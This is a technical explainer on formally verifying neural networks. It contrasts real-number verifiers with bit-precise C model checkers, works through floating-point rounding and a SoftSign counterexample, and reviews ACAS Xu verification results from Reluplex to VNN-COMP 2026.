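# Verifying neural networks: bit-precise software checking and infinite-precision verifiers

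## A network as a mathematical function, as a program and as a running system

Neural network verification uses automated proof to establish that a trained network behaves as required on every input in a given set, whereas testing can only sample that set. Two families of tools attempt such proofs. Infinite-precision verifiers treat the network as a function over the real numbers and ignore the rounding that occurs when a computer runs it. Bit-precise checkers analyze the exact bits that a program computes, including the effects of rounding and overflow. The bit-precise checkers that researchers have tried on neural networks are mostly software model checkers, which engineers otherwise use to find bugs in C programs.

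In *Floating-Point Neural Network Verification at the Software Level*, Manino, Farias and colleagues (2025) report that infinite-precision verifiers scale to more than a million neurons for some properties, while the eight software tools they tested could not reliably check more than one layer at a time. Whether this gap reflects better tools or an easier problem depends on what each tool has proved, and whether the proof applies to the network as a mathematical function, a program or a running system.

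### Networks and specifications

A feedforward network turns a list of n numbers into a list of m numbers through a sequence of layers. A typical layer multiplies its input vector by a matrix of weights, adds a vector of biases, and applies an activation function to each entry of the result. A common choice is ReLU, max(0, x), which keeps positive numbers and replaces negative ones with zero. Each entry of a layer's output is a neuron, computed by applying the activation function to a weighted sum of the layer's inputs plus a bias. Training sets the weights and biases, and verification starts once they are final. Mathematically, the whole network is then a single function f from ℝⁿ to ℝᵐ, composed of simpler functions.

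A specification has the form "x in D_in implies f(x) in D_out", where D_in is a set of inputs and D_out is a set of acceptable outputs. A counterexample is an input in D_in whose output falls outside D_out. For example, ACAS Xu is an aircraft collision-avoidance system whose networks take five measurements of an encounter and choose one of five advisories. Under one well-known specification, the network must not advise "clear of conflict" if the other aircraft is directly ahead and approaching. Here D_in is defined by a range for each of the five measurements.

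The most studied specification is robustness to small input changes. A classifier computes one score per class and picks the class with the highest score, written argmax f(x). The network is robust around an input c, for changes of size up to ε, if

‖x − c‖ ≤ ε implies argmax f(x) = argmax f(c).

For an image, this means that no change to the pixels within ε alters the label. Equivalently, the network is robust around c if the output margin, the score of the chosen class minus the highest other score, stays positive over the whole neighbourhood.

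A proof of robustness covers only that neighbourhood. Covering every realistic input would be better, but in most applications nobody has a mathematical definition of that set. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues (2025) note in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* that the usual substitute is a collection of small regions around known data points.

### Rounding and the order of addition

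Computers cannot store most real numbers, so they usually approximate them in floating point. A floating-point number has a fixed number of significant binary digits and a power of two that sets the scale, much like scientific notation in decimal. Single precision, the 32-bit format that the main machine-learning libraries use by default, has 24 significant bits (it stores 23, since the leading bit of a normal number is always 1). Double precision, the 64-bit format, has 53. The spacing between neighbouring numbers doubles at every power of two. For example, single precision contains exactly the whole numbers between 2^23 and 2^24, but only the even ones between 2^24 and 2^25.

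The exact sum or product of two floating-point numbers usually falls between two neighbouring floating-point numbers. *Floating-point arithmetic* (Boldo, Jeannerod and colleagues, 2023) explains that IEEE 754, the standard since 1985, requires the machine to return the same result as computing exactly and then rounding. By default it rounds to the nearest representable number, and in a tie it takes the neighbour whose significand (the string of significant digits, read as a whole number) is even. Unless the result overflows or is extremely small, a single-precision operation then has a relative error of at most 2^−24, or about 6 parts in 100 million.

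Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, illustrate the effect of rounding with the sum 2^24 + 1 − 2^24. Single precision cannot represent 2^24 + 1 = 16,777,217, which lies midway between the representable numbers 16,777,216 and 16,777,218. The tie rule rounds it to 16,777,216, so the subtraction gives 0. In double precision every step is exact and the result is 1. Single precision also gives 1 if the machine subtracts first, computing 2^24 − 2^24 + 1. Floating-point addition is therefore not associative, meaning that regrouping the terms can change the result.

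This matters for neural networks because a neuron is mostly a long sum, and the order in which a machine adds its terms depends on hardware and software that the network's designer may not control. According to *Numerical accuracy* (2021), part of the documentation for the leading machine-learning library PyTorch, results may differ in their last bits between releases, between platforms, between CPU and GPU, and even between processing an input alone and in a batch. Precision can change too. On recent Nvidia GPUs, PyTorch by default runs convolutions, the main operation in many image networks, in a mode that uses only the first 10 bits of each input's mantissa (the stored part of the significand), even when the data are nominally 32-bit.

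Some operations can give different outputs when run repeatedly on the same input. *Mind the Gap* (2025), a comparison of AI accelerators, describes an operator that produced three different outputs over 10,000 runs with identical inputs on AMD hardware, but behaved deterministically on Nvidia hardware. The variation required an unusual input, an index list with repeated entries.

### Three objects that a verdict can concern

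"The network is safe" can be a statement about any of three things.

It can concern the real function f. This is what infinite-precision verifiers analyse, and what most of the machine-learning literature means by a network.

A claim about a network can concern one fixed program that computes the function f with rounding, in a stated number format and order of operations. This program, written f̂, gives one definite floating-point output for each floating-point input. Many programs correspond to the same f. Manino, Sá Menezes and colleagues (2023), in *NeuroCodeBench*, give the example of the sigmoid activation, which a programmer can write as 1/(1 + e^(−x)) or as 0.5·tanh(0.5x) + 0.5. The two expressions are equal over the real numbers, but as code they differ in speed and rounding.

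Verification can also concern the deployed network, for which a single input may have several possible outputs. Szász and colleagues model this by assigning each input x the set of all outputs that have nonzero probability in a given environment, which includes the number format, hardware, software optimisations and order of operations. Safety then requires every output in that set to be acceptable, for every representable input in D_in.

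A made-up example shows how the verdicts can differ. Suppose the specification requires a positive margin, and a network's margin is well above zero everywhere in D_in except at one input, where the last neuron computes it as 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 − 0.5.

| What computes the margin | Margin at that input | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The real function f | 0.5 | safe |
| A single-precision program, adding left to right | −0.5 | unsafe |
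| A single-precision program, cancelling the two large terms first | 0.5 | safe |
| A double-precision program, adding left to right | 0.5 | safe |
| A single-precision deployment that may use either order | −0.5 or 0.5 | unsafe |

Reversing all four signs produces the opposite error. The real margin is then −0.5, so f violates the specification, but the single-precision program that adds left to right returns 0.5 and satisfies it.

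The example is extreme, and ordinary networks rarely come near it. When a machine adds n terms in single precision, the accumulated error is at most about n × 2^−24 times the sum of their absolute values. For a thousand terms whose absolute values add up to 10, this bound is roughly 0.0006, which is too small to overturn a margin of 0.2. The terms in the table are so large that the bound is about 8, so a margin of 0.5 is too small to guarantee the result. *Reliability Testing of Medical Model Performance under Distributed Deployment* (2026) makes the same point about medical image models, where a numerical difference is harmless while the margin is large and becomes visible only when it changes the leading class.

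Small rounding errors can still matter for two reasons. First, verification looks for the worst input in a region rather than a typical one, and a tool that searches for the largest ε it can prove will push the smallest margin towards zero, where even a tiny error can change the result. Second, the size of the rounding error also depends on the weights, which an attacker may control. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, found no rounding failures among certified test images at the usual values of ε in three normally trained image classifiers, but did find them after adding large biases, chosen to cancel out in real arithmetic, to the same networks.

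Cordeiro and colleagues use the term "implementation gap" for the difference between the network a tool verifies and the network that runs. Verifiers usually read a network from a file in ONNX, a common exchange format that specifies the operations but not the order of the additions inside them. Most publications on verification implicitly assume that a guarantee about the ONNX file also holds for the implementation. The paper lists seven sources of variation, including non-associative addition, parallel execution, compilers that choose among several convolution algorithms according to the workload, runtimes that fuse neighbouring layers, and mathematical libraries that differ in how they round functions such as the exponential.

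Some items on the list don't affect a network that has already been trained. Randomness in training produces different weights, and therefore a different f, which is a separate problem. Two of the accuracy differences in the paper also don't measure the effect of rounding on a fixed network. The 2.9% difference came from repeating a training run on different platforms, and the 6% difference came from a whole image-recognition pipeline, including camera noise.

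*TorchLean* (2026), a framework for neural networks in the proof assistant Lean, gives a network two separate formal meanings, one over the real numbers and one in a bit-level model of 32-bit arithmetic.

### Soundness and completeness

A verifier may return "safe", "unsafe" or "unknown". It is sound if it never returns "safe" when the specification fails. It is complete if, given enough time and memory, it can settle every instance as "safe" or "unsafe". Soundness alone is easy to achieve, since a tool that always returns "unknown" is sound. Szász and colleagues use a weaker notion of completeness, which requires only that the tool return "safe" whenever the specification holds. By this definition, a tool that searches for counterexamples and returns "safe" when it finds none is complete, though it is not sound.

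Both properties are relative to a model of the network. A verifier can be sound for f but unsound for a program that computes f, which is the distinction Szász and colleagues draw between theoretical and practical soundness. A separate problem, easily confused with this one, is that most verifiers compute in floating point, so rounding inside the verifier can also corrupt a proof. Using exact fractions or always rounding bounds outwards prevents this and makes the proof about f trustworthy. It does not show that the proof holds for the program that runs, because, as Murray points out, rounding enters separately in the network's execution and in the verifier's calculation.

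Whether an input is a counterexample also depends on whether the network is treated as a function, a program or a running system. Manino and colleagues took a small ReLU network, with five inputs and three hidden layers of 64 neurons, from VNN-COMP, the annual competition for neural network verifiers. Five leading tools had returned counterexamples for it. When the researchers translated the network into C, compiled it and ran it on those inputs, none of the inputs violated the specification. Anyone with the program can catch this kind of error by running it on the proposed input. A wrong "safe" verdict is more dangerous because it gives no specific input to test.

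### Safety-critical systems and the gap in scale

Arithmetic that is correct on paper has failed in practice. On 25 February 1991, the day before corrected software arrived, a Patriot air-defence battery at Dhahran, Saudi Arabia, failed to engage an incoming Scud missile, which struck a barracks and killed 28 American soldiers. According to *Patriot Missile Defense* (1992), the US General Accounting Office's report on the incident, the system counted time in tenths of a second and converted the count to a real number in 24-bit registers. The conversion lost a little precision, and the error grew the longer the system ran. After about 100 hours, the clock was off by 0.34 seconds, enough to shift the radar's search area by 687 metres.

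The Patriot's fault lay in a limited-precision conversion rather than in IEEE 754 arithmetic, and the system contained no neural network. The case is still relevant because a proof about the tracking formula over the real numbers would not have revealed the fault. Manino and colleagues cite it together with the loss of a $370 million space rocket to a type-conversion error. Numerical software now runs in trains, aircraft and partly automated cars. Boldo and colleagues warn that the arithmetic of specialised machine-learning hardware is often not documented well enough to prove anything about it.

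For such systems, a proof about the running program is more useful than a proof about f, but the tools that verify f scale to larger networks. Why do the two kinds of tool differ so much in scale? What does each kind prove, and under which assumptions? Is the real function easier to verify, or are its tools just better engineered for the task? We cannot tell from network sizes alone, because the tools differ in more than their treatment of rounding. Infinite-precision verifiers exploit the layered structure of networks, bounding each neuron and splitting the problem into cases. Software model checkers accept any kind of C program, translate it into logical formulas, and have to account for memory and library functions as well as arithmetic.

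The finite number of floating-point inputs also doesn't settle which problem is easier. A checker could in principle try every input, and Boldo and colleagues recommend doing so for a function of one 32-bit variable. But an ACAS Xu network takes five inputs, and five 32-bit variables have 2^160 combinations of bit patterns, which is too many to try.

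## Checking the SoftSign function bit by bit

A network's program can differ from the network's mathematical function over the real numbers, even in a single activation function. SoftSign, defined as x / (1 + |x|), maps any number to between −1 and 1, and network designers use it as a replacement for the sigmoid that takes less computation. Over the real numbers it never decreases, because for x ≥ 0 it equals 1 − 1/(1 + x), which rises with x, and the function is symmetric about the origin. Manino and colleagues show that in 32-bit floating point it sometimes decreases.

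### A counterexample by hand

The example uses the inputs x₁ = 15 and x₂ = 15 + 3·2^−20, or 15.00000286 in decimal. Single-precision numbers between 8 and 16 are 2^−20 apart, so x₂ is the third representable number above 15.

For x₁ nothing rounds. The denominator is 16 and the quotient is 15/16 = 0.9375, both exactly representable.

For x₂ the exact denominator is 16 + 3·2^−20. Above 16 the spacing doubles to 2^−19, which puts this sum midway between 16 + 2^−19 and 16 + 2^−18. Ties round to the neighbour with the even significand, which is 16 + 2^−18. The denominator has therefore grown by four steps of 2^−20, while the numerator has grown by only three. Their exact quotient is about 0.9375 − 0.75·2^−24. Numbers between 0.5 and 1 are 2^−24 apart, so the division returns 0.9375 − 2^−24, and the output decreases even though the input increased.

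The true value of SoftSign at x₂ is slightly above 0.9375, by about a fifth of the spacing, so computing it exactly and rounding once would give 0.9375 again. A single rounding never reverses the order of two numbers. SoftSign rounds twice, and the error from the addition passes into the division. Working through the next few inputs in the same way shows the output wobbling:

| Input x | 1 + x after rounding | Computed SoftSign |
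|---|---|---|
| 15 | 16 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 1·2^−20 | 16 | 0.9375 + 2^−24 |
| 15 + 2·2^−20 | 16 + 2^−19 | 0.9375 |
| 15 + 3·2^−20 | 16 + 2^−18 | 0.9375 − 2^−24 |
| 15 + 4·2^−20 | 16 + 2^−18 | 0.9375 |

The SoftSign function never decreases, but the program that computes it sometimes does, so a tool that works over the real numbers would certify a property that the program doesn't have.

### The program and its assertion

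A software verifier takes its specification as an assertion inside the program. The following C program is a variant of the one in the NeuroCodeBench 2.0 benchmark:

```c
#include <assert.h>
#include <math.h>

float nondet_float(void);            /* no body: may return any float */

float softsign(float x) {
    float d = 1.0f + fabsf(x);
    return x / d;
}

int main(void) {
    float x1 = nondet_float();
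    float x2 = nondet_float();
    if (isfinite(x1) && isfinite(x2) && x1 <= x2)
        assert(softsign(x1) <= softsign(x2));
    return 0;
}
```

The `if` condition represents D_in, here a set of pairs of inputs, and the assertion represents D_out. The condition excludes infinities because SoftSign of infinity is infinity divided by infinity, which IEEE 754 defines as NaN ("not a number"). Any `<=` comparison with NaN is false, so without the exclusion the assertion would fail for a reason unrelated to rounding.

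Manino and colleagues established the correct answers for their activation functions by running each function on every possible input. A layer has too many possible inputs for that, so the verifier has to analyze them all at once.

### From program to formula

CBMC and ESBMC are bounded model checkers. They unroll a program's loops to a fixed depth, turn the program into one logical formula, and pass that to a solver. *The C Bounded Model Checker* (Kroening, Schrammel and Tautschnig, 2023) describes the steps in CBMC. CBMC first rewrites the C code in a simpler language where conditional jumps replace loops and branches. It inserts any automatic checks the user has requested as further assertions. Then it replaces each loop with copies of its body and expresses the resulting program as equations.

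The equations need one more change. A program may assign to the same variable many times, whereas a variable in a formula has one value, so the tool gives every assignment a fresh name (programmers call the result static single assignment form). After this step the SoftSign program amounts to

- d₁ = 1 ⊕ |x₁| and y₁ = x₁ ⊘ d₁
- d₂ = 1 ⊕ |x₂| and y₂ = x₂ ⊘ d₂
- x₁ and x₂ are finite, x₁ ≤ x₂, and not (y₁ ≤ y₂)

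where ⊕ and ⊘ stand for addition and division with rounding. The last line contains the negated assertion. Any solution of the formula is therefore a counterexample, and if there is no solution the assertion holds for every input.

SoftSign has no loops. For a program that does, how much the verdict establishes depends on how deeply the tool unrolls them. *Software Verification with CPAchecker 3.0* (2024), the guide to another verifier, says the answer is "true" only if the tool has unrolled every loop completely, and "unknown" if it has found no error but some loop could run longer. Kroening and colleagues give an example of a locking program that passes at depth one and fails at depth two. CBMC can insert an assertion that no loop runs past the chosen depth, and a check that passes with this assertion is a proof.

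The loops in a feedforward network's code run over a fixed number of neurons and weights, so they can always be unrolled completely. Unrolling makes the formula large, however, because it produces one multiplication and one addition for every weight in the network. The inner loop of a neuron, `s = s + w[i] * x[i]`, becomes s₁ = s₀ ⊕ (w₀ ⊗ x₀), then s₂ = s₁ ⊕ (w₁ ⊗ x₁), and so on.

Nothing so far commits the checker to floating point. *SMT-Based Bounded Model Checking for Embedded ANSI-C Software* (2009), which replaced CBMC's back end with SMT solvers, notes that these solvers can model program variables as bit-vectors or as integers and real numbers. With real numbers, the SoftSign formula has no solution, so the verdict is "safe". ESBMC once had a similar error because it originally treated floats as fixed-point numbers, with a set number of digits after the point, as Gadelha, Cordeiro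 and Nicole recount in *An Efficient Floating-Point Bit-Blasting API for Verifying C Programs* (2020). An assertion that 0.1 + 0.2 equals 0.3 holds under that model but fails in double precision.

### Arithmetic as a Boolean circuit

To keep the rounding, the checker or its solver bit-blasts the formula. Each 32-bit number becomes 32 true-or-false variables, and each operation becomes the logic circuit that would compute it in hardware. The circuit then becomes a list of clauses, each requiring at least one of a few variables to have a given value. The basic component is a full adder, which adds three bits. *Encoding Linear Constraints into SAT* (2020) encodes each full adder in 14 clauses, so adding two 24-bit integers takes about 24 × 14 = 336 clauses.

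Floating-point addition is much more complicated. *Building Better Bit-Blasting for Floating-Point Problems* (Brain, Schanda and Sun, 2019) describes the classical circuit as four stages: unpack, operate, round and pack. The sum 1 + x₂ goes through them as follows.

1. Unpacking splits each number into sign, exponent and significand. Here x₂ has exponent 3 and the number 1 has exponent 0.
2. The circuit shifts the significand of 1 three places to the right so that the two line up, and adds. The exact result has 25 bits: a one, 22 zeros and two more ones.
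3. Only 24 bits fit. The first bit to fall off, the guard bit, is 1. A "sticky" bit records whether any later bit was 1, and here it is 0. Together they mean an exact tie. The last bit kept is 1, so the significand is odd and the circuit rounds up to 16 + 2^−18.
4. Packing reassembles the 32-bit pattern, or substitutes the pattern for infinity or NaN if one applies.

Adding two particular floating-point numbers takes a few steps, but the formula has to describe addition for all numbers at once. It needs a shifter that handles every possible difference in exponents, and a search for the leading 1 in case two nearly equal numbers cancel. According to Gadelha and colleagues, ESBMC doubles the width of the significands before rounding when it encodes multiplication, and encodes division as repeated subtraction.

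Brillout, Kroening and Wahl (2009), in *Abstraction techniques for Floating-Point Arithmetic*, published sizes for the circuits in a procedure built on CBMC:

| Significand bits | Add or subtract | Rounding part | Multiply or divide | Rounding part |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 1,035 | 572 | 1,048 | 674 |
| 23 (single precision) | 2,554 | 1,447 | 6,250 | 2,258 |
| 52 (double precision) | 5,153 | 2,923 | 25,104 | 5,742 |

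The figures in their slides have no unit, though they seem likely to be gates or Boolean variables. The slides also list 6,550 for the single-precision multiplier, but its stages add up to 6,250. The proportions are still informative. In the single-precision adder, the addition itself accounts for 420 of the 2,554, about a sixth, and rounding for more than half. Going from single to double precision doubles the size of the adder but quadruples that of the multiplier, as expected when every bit of one factor is multiplied by every bit of the other.

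### The formula for one layer

A fully connected layer with n inputs and m outputs performs nm multiplications and, counting the biases, nm additions. At the sizes above, one multiplication and one addition together come to about 8,800, so the layer comes to about 8,800·nm. This gives

- about 17,600 for the SoftSign program, with its two additions and two divisions,
- about 880,000 for a layer with 10 inputs and 10 outputs,
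- about 36 million for a layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs.

These figures are rough and probably too high. The weights of a trained network are constants, and every zero bit in a constant removes one row of the multiplier. If half the bits are zero, this saves about a fifth of the total. Later encodings are also more compact than the one from 2009. Neither saving changes how the total grows with nm.

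For scale, Kroening and colleagues show CBMC checking a C function that computes the absolute value of an integer. The formula has 221 variables and 203 clauses. The solver takes 4 milliseconds to find the one input that overflows, −2,147,483,648, whose positive counterpart does not fit in 32 bits. Over the real numbers, the weighted sums of the 64-by-64 layer are 64 linear equations with 64 coefficients each.

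### Why these formulas are hard to solve

Solving time can grow much faster than the size of the formula. Vinayakumar (2026), in *Deciding Scale Placement in MXFP4 Dot Products with Integer Arithmetic*, measured this on dot products, the operation inside every neuron. The inputs were four-bit numbers with a shared power-of-two scale for each vector, and the arithmetic was single precision. The task was to prove that applying the scales before the summation gives the same result as applying them afterwards, for scales within a safe range. Bitwuzla, the fastest floating-point solver tested, took 14 seconds for two terms, 499 seconds for four, and at least 69,238 seconds (more than 19 hours) for eight. The formula roughly doubles at each step, while the time grew by a factor of 35 and then at least 139.

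The same eight-term question took under five seconds once Vinayakumar had restated it in integer arithmetic. Within the chosen range, every intermediate result is an exact multiple of one power of two, so the restated formula needs no rounding circuits. The question itself was easy and the 19 hours were due to the encoding, so a slow proof is not reliable evidence that the underlying problem is hard. An ordinary layer can't be simplified this way, because the product of two 24-bit significands usually needs rounding.

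Over the reals, the proof that SoftSign never decreases is short. For non-negative inputs, multiplying out x₁/(1 + x₁) ≤ x₂/(1 + x₂) gives x₁ + x₁x₂ ≤ x₂ + x₁x₂, and cancelling the common term leaves x₁ ≤ x₂. This uses the distributive law and exact cancellation, neither of which holds in rounded arithmetic. Brain and colleagues note that rounded arithmetic is not a well-studied algebra and supports few symbolic methods. It also has many special cases. With five kinds of number (normal, subnormal, zero, infinity and NaN) and five rounding modes, a single addition can split into 125 cases.

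A neuron's sum loses its linearity in the same way. Over the reals, a solver can add up inequalities about the inputs, weighted by the coefficients, and obtain a bound on the output in one step. With rounding, the sum becomes a step function with an enormous number of tiny steps. Bit-blasting hides even the overall shape of this function, because the solver works on separate bits. When the solver reaches a contradiction, it learns a clause that excludes one combination of bits, and that clause may cover very few other cases. A bound such as "this partial sum stays below 4" would be far more useful, but short clauses about the circuit don't usually express such facts. Gadelha and colleagues saw signs of this loss when they tested the solver MathSAT on 466 programs. It handled 85 more programs with its native treatment of floating point than with bit-blasted input, and those programs contained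 chains of multiplications.

Addition remains commutative, and *Proofdoors and Efficiency of CDCL Solvers* (2026) shows that the bit-level formula for a + b = b + a breaks into small pieces, one for each stage and bit position, which a solver can handle one at a time. This works because the circuits for a + b and b + a compute matching intermediate results, whereas circuits that add three or more numbers in different orders do not.

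One remedy is to approximate. The method of Brillout and colleagues alternates between two simplified formulas. The first allows more results than actual rounding would, so a proof about it also holds for the program. The second allows only operations whose results are exact at a reduced precision, so any counterexample to it is genuine. The method raises the precision until it finds a proof or a genuine counterexample. They concede that this does not help with some formulas, and give the failure of associativity as an example. It does not help with SoftSign either, since SoftSign's counterexamples arise only from rounding, which the second formula forbids.

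Even so, bit-blasting has been hard to beat. Brain and colleagues compared nine solver configurations on eleven collections of floating-point problems, and a bit-blasting solver with their improved circuits solved the most problems in all but two collections. One exception was a collection designed to expose the weaknesses of bit-blasting, where an interval-based solver solved 69% of the problems, theirs solved 61%, and Z3, which also uses bit-blasting, solved 33%. The two bit-blasting solvers differed more from each other than the better one did from the interval-based solver, and Brain and colleagues found the same pattern in their results more generally. Poor results from today's checkers may therefore be partly due to their implementation, as well as to the difficulty of the problem.

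The leading solvers still bit-blast, according to *Accelerating Floating-Point Satisfiability Solving via Gradient Normalization* (2026). That paper and *Scalable Floating-Point Satisfiability via Staged Optimization* (2026) both treat a floating-point formula as a function to minimise and search numerically for a solution. The latter reports solving more large benchmarks than any competing solver. Numerical search is a natural way to find counterexamples, but it is much weaker at proving that there are none, which a "safe" verdict requires. Brain and colleagues observed this weakness in earlier methods of this kind.

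### Intervals in place of bits

Abstract interpretation trades precision for speed. It runs the program on sets of values, commonly intervals, and widens each interval to contain every result that rounding could produce. Intervals suit floating point because rounded addition preserves order, so if a < b then a ⊕ s ≤ b ⊕ s. Gadelha and colleagues mention the analyser Astrée, which accounts for all possible rounding errors in C programs and has been applied to Airbus flight-control software.

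Interval analysis is fast but imprecise on SoftSign, which equals x / (1 + x) for nonnegative x. If x lies in [0, 15], then 1 + x lies in [1, 16], and dividing the two intervals gives [0, 15]. The true range is about [0, 0.9375]. The computed range is sound but nearly useless, because the analysis treats the x in the numerator and the x in the denominator as independent. Splitting the input into smaller intervals gives tighter results but creates more cases to check. For x in [14, 15], the result is [0.875, 1], against a true range of about [0.933, 0.938].

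Splitting the intervals cannot make interval analysis decide the assertion in the C program. The intervals for x₁ and x₂ do not include the constraint x₁ ≤ x₂, so whenever they overlap, the analysis cannot rule out a decrease in the output. It would return "unknown" both for the 32-bit program, where the assertion fails, and for an ideal SoftSign that rounded only once, where the assertion holds. It also does not produce a counterexample to run.

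Intervals are more useful for checking limits on a network's output, which is what specifications usually set. A layer with 64 inputs and 64 outputs needs about 4,000 interval multiplications and as many additions, which a computer finishes almost instantly. The infinite-precision verifiers also bound neurons, so they can handle larger networks than CBMC and ESBMC partly because they use bounds instead of bits, regardless of what they assume about rounding.

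### What a "safe" verdict assumes

A bit-precise proof holds for one exact interpretation of the program. For their benchmark, Manino and colleagues specify 32-bit arithmetic that follows IEEE 754 and a mathematical library that follows the C99 standard. The CProver manual's *Floating Point* page details the choices of interpretation for CBMC, some of which would change the result for SoftSign.

CBMC evaluates an expression in the precision of its operands, but many compilers for 32-bit x86 processors use an older arithmetic unit that keeps extra digits in intermediate results. With those extra digits, 1 + x₂ is exact and the quotient is at least 0.9375, so this counterexample does not occur.

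The default rounding mode is to the nearest number, and the user can select another. With rounding towards zero, the pair x₁, x₂ is no longer a counterexample, but the pair 15 + 2^−20, 15 + 2^−19 is. The output falls from 0.9375 + 2^−24 to 0.9375 as the input rises from the first value to the second.

Many processors have a fused multiply-add instruction that computes w·x + b with a single rounding at the end, and compilers may use it without being told to. CBMC assumes two roundings. If w and x are both 1 + 2^−12 and b is −(1 + 2^−11), the neuron's sum is 0 with two roundings but 2^−24 with one, so a ReLU that is off in the verified program is on in the program that runs.

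The loop in the C code fixes the order in which terms are summed, and the proof covers only that order. Vinayakumar constructs a dot product of 32 terms whose exact value is about 3.34 × 10^38, just inside the range of single precision. When the terms are summed from left to right, the running total passes the upper limit after 29 terms and becomes infinity, before the last terms can bring it back down. Summing them in pairs, as a balanced tree, gives the correct finite value. Compiler options such as GCC's `-ffast-math` permit this kind of reordering, and the manual advises switching them off.

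**Library functions.** CBMC has very limited support for functions such as the exponential. SoftSign escapes the problem because it needs only an absolute value.

The checker itself can have bugs too, because floating-point circuits are easy to encode incorrectly. While testing their own encoding, Brain and colleagues traced tens of thousands of wrong answers to hundreds of bugs across the existing solvers. Gadelha and colleagues saw no wrong answers from ESBMC on their 466 programs, but they describe this as empirical evidence, not proof that the encoding is correct.

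A verifier's verdict covers only what the assertions express. When Kroening and colleagues ran CBMC on their absolute-value function without enabling any checks, it reported success because it had nothing to prove. An impossible precondition has the same effect, because every assertion inside an `if` block passes when no input satisfies the condition.

### Errors that exist only in the program

Some failures, such as overflow and memory errors, have no counterpart in the function over the real numbers, so no proof about that function can rule them out. Softmax, a common last layer, turns scores into probabilities by dividing the exponential of each score by the sum of all the exponentials. Over the reals, the results always lie between 0 and 1. In single precision, e^89 exceeds the largest finite number, about 3.4 × 10^38, so a direct implementation given a score of 89 divides infinity by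 infinity and returns NaN. Similarly, a loop that runs one step too far reads whatever memory lies after the weight array, but the mathematical description of a layer includes no such memory.

CBMC can generate assertions against such errors automatically. The CProver manual's *Automatically Generating Properties* page lists checks for array bounds, invalid pointers, memory leaks, division by zero, arithmetic overflow and NaN. According to Debian's manual page, some of these checks are on by default from version 6.0, including those for array bounds, pointers and floating-point division by zero. The NaN check flags an operation that creates a NaN, such as 0.0/0.0, but not one that passes on an existing NaN. A NaN in a network's input data can therefore spread through every layer without triggering the check, unless the specification rules out NaN inputs.

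## Verifying the ACAS Xu collision-avoidance networks over the real numbers

Infinite-precision verifiers can use the ordinary algebra that made the SoftSign proof short. The ACAS Xu networks are a realistic test of how well this approach works. Researchers have tested verifiers on them since 2017, so the results also show how much the tools have improved.

### The networks and their ten properties

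ACAS X is a system that advises aircraft how to avoid mid-air collisions, and ACAS Xu is its version for unmanned aircraft. The developers of ACAS Xu first stored the advisories in a lookup table. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) report in *Reluplex* that the table took more than 2 GB of memory, a concern for certified aircraft hardware, and that 45 small neural networks could replace it in less than 3 MB.

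The table has seven inputs. Two of them, the time until vertical separation is lost and the previous advisory, select one of the 45 networks. The other five go into that network: the distance to the intruder (the other aircraft), the angle to it, its relative heading and the two speeds. The network computes a score for each of five advisories, which are "clear of conflict", a weak left or right turn (1.5 degrees per second) and a strong left or right turn (3 degrees per second). The system issues the advisory with the lowest score.

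Earlier certification work tested the system in 1.5 million simulated encounters, but left the encounters between them unchecked. Katz and colleagues wrote ten properties that cover whole regions of encounters and tried to prove them with a new tool, Reluplex.

| Property | Requirement | Networks | Result in 2017 | Total time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | If the intruder is distant and much slower, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | proved on 41, timed out on 4 | 110 hours for the proofs |
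| 2 | In similar conditions, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | proved on 1, false on 35 | 23 hours |
| 3, 4 | If the intruder is directly ahead, the advisory is never "clear of conflict" | 42 each | proved on all | 11 hours |
| 5 | If the intruder is near and approaching from the left, the advisory is "strong right" | 1 | proved | 5 hours |
| 7 | If vertical separation is large, the advisory is never a strong turn | 1 | timed out | |
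| 8 | If vertical separation is large and the last advisory was "weak left", the next is "weak left" or "clear of conflict" | 1 | false | 11 hours |
| 6, 9, 10 | The advisory is consistent across other regions | 1 each | proved | 83 hours |

The failure of property 2 on 35 networks turned out to be harmless. The networks are strongly biased towards repeating the previous advisory, so they may keep advising a turn when the intruder is already far away. The researchers decided that this was acceptable, so the property was stricter than necessary.

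### How Reluplex worked

Reluplex extends the simplex method, an algorithm for solving systems of linear inequalities. It uses separate variables for each ReLU's input and output, and temporarily allows their values to violate the ReLU function. It then repairs these violations one by one. It splits the problem into two cases, one with the ReLU on and one with it off, only after repairing the same ReLU five times.

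Reluplex keeps tightening the range of each variable as it runs. If a ReLU's input can only be positive, the ReLU must be on and needs no split. Katz and colleagues found that splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs often determined whether the others were on or off. The 41 proofs of property 1 took about 37,000 splits each, far fewer than the 2^300 conceivable on-off combinations of a network's 300 ReLUs.

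General-purpose solvers did worse than Reluplex on eight easier problems about two of the networks. The task in each was to find an input that raises one output to at least a given constant, and such an input exists in all eight cases. With four hours per problem, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSAT solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial optimiser, solved three in about a second each and timed out on the rest. Reluplex solved all eight in at most 93 seconds each.

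None of these solvers had to model the network's rounding, but most still failed. Eight questions tested on solvers from 2017 are a small sample, but the result suggests that ignoring rounding does not by itself make a network easy to verify. The solver also needs direct support for ReLUs. Katz and colleagues attribute the SMT solvers' poor results to the lack of this support and to their use of exact arithmetic, which is slow.

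### The same networks in 2026

In 2019, Katz and several of the same researchers published Marabou, a successor to Reluplex, and used it to check properties 1 to 4 on all 45 networks. The VNN-COMP competition uses these four properties on all 45 networks and six others on one network each, for 186 instances in total.

*The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen et al., 2026) describes the latest edition of the competition, held in July 2026. Marabou did not enter. The time limit for each ACAS Xu instance was 116 seconds, and three tools (α,β-CROWN, Vibecheck and PyRAT) settled all 186 instances. They proved the property in 139 and found a counterexample in 47.

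The competition's list of running times appears to follow the order of the properties. If so, PyRAT proved property 1 on every network in less than three seconds, whereas Reluplex took 2.7 hours on average and timed out on four networks. Property 7, which Reluplex could not settle, is false, and α,β-CROWN found a counterexample in 0.4 seconds. Properties 3 and 4 each fail on three of the 45 networks, which is consistent with Reluplex having proved each property on only 42.

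The hardware has changed too, and the three leading tools had a GPU available. But nnenum, a tool that ran only on ordinary processors, also proved all 139 true instances, so GPUs cannot account for the whole improvement. (It found fewer counterexamples, and the organisers penalised it for one incorrect result.)

### One linear program for each activation pattern

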